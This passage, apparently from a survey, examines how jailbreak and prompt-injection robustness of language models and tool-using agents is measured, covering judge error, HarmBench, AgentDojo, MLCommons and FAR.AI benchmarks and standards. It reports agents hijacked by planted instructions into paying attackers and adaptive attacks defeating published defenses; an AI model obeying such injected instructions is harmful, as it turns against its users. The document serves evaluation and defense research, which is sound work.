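Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed against two models half of the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the expected reported success rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if $t$ and $f$ are 76% and 16% for one model and 90% and 30% for the other. A tester who knows $t$ and $f$ can correct the reported rate by subtracting $f$ and dividing the result by $t - f$, which gives 50% for both models. Estimating $t$ and $f$ requires human labels for each model, and often for each attack. The correction also fails when a judge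 is close to guessing, because $t - f$ is then close to zero and a tiny error in either figure changes the answer drastically.

### Model families, chat formats and closed services

HarmBench's results show why testing one kind of language model is a poor way to judge the robustness of others. Mazeika and colleagues compared models with 7 to 70 billion parameters from six families. Attack success rates were similar within a family, whatever the model's size, but differed greatly between families. Every attack they tried had a low success rate on at least one model, and every model did poorly against at least one attack. Ranking models by a single attack would therefore mostly show which families that attack works best against.

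Small technical settings can also favor one model over another. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the maximum response length could change success rates by up to 30% when the judge looked for phrases. They fixed the limit at 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). A common limit makes the test uniform, but it may cut off a model that writes a long introduction before the harmful part.

The chat format matters for a similar reason. Developers train a chat model on conversations in a particular template, with markers that separate the user's words from the model's and from the operator's standing instructions. A tester who leaves out the template, or uses another model's, tests the safeguards under conditions they were not trained for. Giving every model identical text is therefore not necessarily fair. An assessor should look for a statement that each model ran with its own template,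 and for the exact standing instructions, because developers can add safety rules to them.

Many leading models are available only through a company's online service, so testers can't compute gradients and often can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter. Rando and colleagues add that companies update these services without announcing it, so a second team may unknowingly test a different system. Two rates measured a month apart under the same model name may not be comparable. Some researchers avoid closed models for this reason. *A Coin Flip for Safety* excluded them partly because sending harmful requests often got accounts suspended. This makes its results easier to reproduce, but they don't cover the systems most people use.

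### Tests of agents that use tools

An agent is a language model that can act through tools, for example by sending email or paying bills. These tools make prompt injection more dangerous, but they also make it easier to judge whether an attack succeeded. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents in simulated office software, team chat, travel booking and banking. An ordinary program then checks the simulated accounts to see whether, say, money has gone to the attacker. The benchmark avoids language-model judges because an instruction that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too.

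AgentDojo has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. The team paired every task with every goal in the same setting:

| Setting | User tasks | Attacker goals | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office software | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Team chat | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The 629 cases are far from independent, since each goal is paired with at least 16 tasks. An agent that reliably refuses one banking goal passes all 16 of its cases, so the sampling error is larger than the formula for 629 independent cases gives.

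Debenedetti and colleagues report three figures: the share of tasks the agent completes without an attack, the share it completes correctly during one, and the share of cases in which the attacker's goal is met. All three are necessary. An agent that does nothing is perfectly safe by the third measure, and only the first two reveal that it is useless. In the original experiments, even the best agents completed less than 66% of the tasks without an attack, and attacks against them succeeded in less than 25% of cases.

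More capable agents tended to be easier to attack, probably because weak ones often failed at the attacker's task even after accepting it. Suppose a weak agent accepts 60% of planted instructions but completes only a fifth of those it accepts, while a strong agent accepts 30% and completes four-fifths. The attacker succeeds 12% of the time against the weak agent and 24% against the strong one, even though the strong one accepts half as many instructions. Testers could detect this effect by giving each agent the attacker's tasks as ordinary requests and reporting how many it completes.

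Different agents are also hard to test with the same setup. Debenedetti and colleagues gave two Claude models an extra prompt that their developer recommended, and gave Llama 3 a special prompt because it had no built-in way to call tools. These adjustments seem fair, but each score then measures a combination of model, prompt and tools.

*StepGuard* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, with longer tasks, plans that change along the way, and helpful instructions from third parties. Including helpful instructions closes a loophole, because if every outside instruction in a test is malicious, a defense can get a perfect security score by ignoring all of them. A real assistant often has to follow helpful outside instructions, for example when a website explains how to complete a booking.

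### What HarmBench covers and leaves out

Mazeika and colleagues designed HarmBench around three aims that correspond closely to the three criteria. *Breadth* means covering many kinds of harmful behavior, which is part of completeness. *Comparability* means testing every method under the same settings, which is necessary for universality but doesn't guarantee it. *Robust metrics* means using a judge that attackers and defenders can't easily fool, which is part of validity.

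HarmBench has 510 harmful behaviors, ranging from cybercrime to harassment and copyright violations, and 110 of them involve images. Some requests come with a long context, so the attacker couldn't look up the answer. The first experiments ran 18 attack methods on 33 models. Before accepting a judge, the team also checked it on responses that begin with a refusal and then comply, on random harmless paragraphs, and on harmful answers to some other request. Many earlier judges failed these simple checks.

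HarmBench covers harms broadly but attackers much more narrowly. It tests one exchange at a time, whereas a real user can continue the conversation. Cisco (2026), which sells AI security products, reports that attack success rates for single exchanges and for longer conversations differed by as much as 55 percentage points for the same model. Longer conversations had the higher rate for some models and the lower rate for others, so adding a fixed amount to single-exchange scores would not correct them.

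HarmBench also takes the model's most likely response each time, with no random variation. This makes results repeatable but misses failures that appear only when someone repeats a request. A model that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of showing no failures in 300 independent tries, so finding none in 300 tries is still consistent with a failure rate of about 1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) focuses on such rare failures and on how much evidence a single test can provide.

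A fixed list of attacks is an even weaker test of a new defense. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defenses with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks had success rates above 90% against most of the defenses, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

### Newer benchmarks and standards

MLCommons, an industry consortium, has tried to standardize jailbreak testing. Its *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* introduces version 0.5 of a benchmark for text and for text combined with images. The benchmark's main measure is the Resilience Gap, the difference between a system's ordinary safety score and its score under attack. MLCommons tested 39 models, and all of them scored worse under attack.

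A system with a larger gap between its normal score and its score under attack can still be the safer one. Suppose system A responds safely to 95% of requests normally and 80% under attack, while system B does so for 60% and 55%. A's gap is 15 points and B's is five, but A is much safer in both conditions. The score under attack should therefore decide the comparison. The gap is more useful for finding out whether a system's main weakness is its ordinary behavior or its response to attacks.

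The MLCommons benchmark tests systems with a common procedure, which makes them easier to compare, and covers a range of hazards, which makes it more complete. But its attacks are already widely known, so developers can train against them. Version 0.5 also doesn't name the systems it tested, so buyers can't use the results to choose a product.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organization FAR.AI, compares four leading models under identical conditions by how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Measuring cost allows testers to set a budget for attacks on text, as distance does for images, and avoids the arbitrary choice of how many tries to allow. As with distance, the measured cost is only an upper limit on the minimum needed, so the ranking is fair only if the testers searched equally hard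 for cheap attacks on all four models.

Official guidance has so far dealt more with ordinary benchmarks. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, invited comments until March 31, 2026, on a draft guide to testing language models. NIST names validity, transparency and reproducibility as its goals, but only validity is one of the three criteria. Reproducibility helps others check a result, but a test can give the same result every time and still be much harder for some models than for others.

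NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published a best-practice document in July that explicitly excludes adversarial testing and tests of agents. An evaluation that follows the document may be well run, but following it is not evidence that anyone tested the model's robustness properly.

The international standards bodies plan two more relevant documents. ISO/IEC TS 42119-7 is meant to give "technology-agnostic guidance" on adversarial testing of AI systems, an aim close to universality. ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 is meant to cover systems that take and produce text, including how to interpret the results. Its scope would allow it to require the details that comparisons most often lack, such as the number of tries and the judge's error rates on each model.

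### Are language models harder to evaluate than image classifiers?

Rando and colleagues think robustness is harder to test in language models than in image classifiers, and they worry that another decade of work may produce little meaningful progress. They point out that researchers still struggle with small changes to images, even though that problem has a clear goal, a fixed limit on the size of the changes and good automatic attacks. For language models, testers have to judge harm in free text and search an enormous space of possible inputs, and people still often find better attacks than programs do. Testers also have to check that a defended model remains useful. Accuracy on unaltered images measures this for a classifier, but no single test covers everything people do with a language model.

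They also discuss several replies. One is that the field has moved from toy problems to real ones, so slower progress reflects more ambitious goals. That may be true, but it doesn't make the measurements more reliable. Another is that preventing jailbreaks should be easier than classifying images, because the model only has to avoid certain outputs and doesn't have to get every answer right. Rando and colleagues answer that dangerous knowledge can take many forms, which makes it hard to define which outputs to forbid.

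Some people argue that companies don't need a perfectly robust model if filters and monitoring make failures rare enough. Rando and colleagues accept that these layers protect users, but object that outsiders can't rigorously test complicated, secret systems. Others point out that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues grant that this may generally be true, but they distinguish average from worst-case behavior and see very little improvement in the worst case.

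Rando and colleagues' case is stronger for harmful text than for hijacked agents. In AgentDojo, a program can check whether the attacker got the money, about as objectively as a tester can check an image label. They acknowledge this, but note that realistic tasks are expensive to build and that the environments are still simulations. The attacker's possible inputs are also unlimited, so a precise check on success doesn't show that the search for attacks was thorough.

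They recommend that a paper state whether it aims to demonstrate a real vulnerability or advance scientific understanding. A single harmful response can be enough to demonstrate a vulnerability, even if nobody can define harm exactly. To advance understanding, they favor narrow problems with formal definitions, like the small pixel changes used in image research. For example, a problem might let the attacker make only a short addition to a fixed request and count only one exact action as success. Its results would be easier to compare than today's jailbreak rates, but they would support a much narrower claim.
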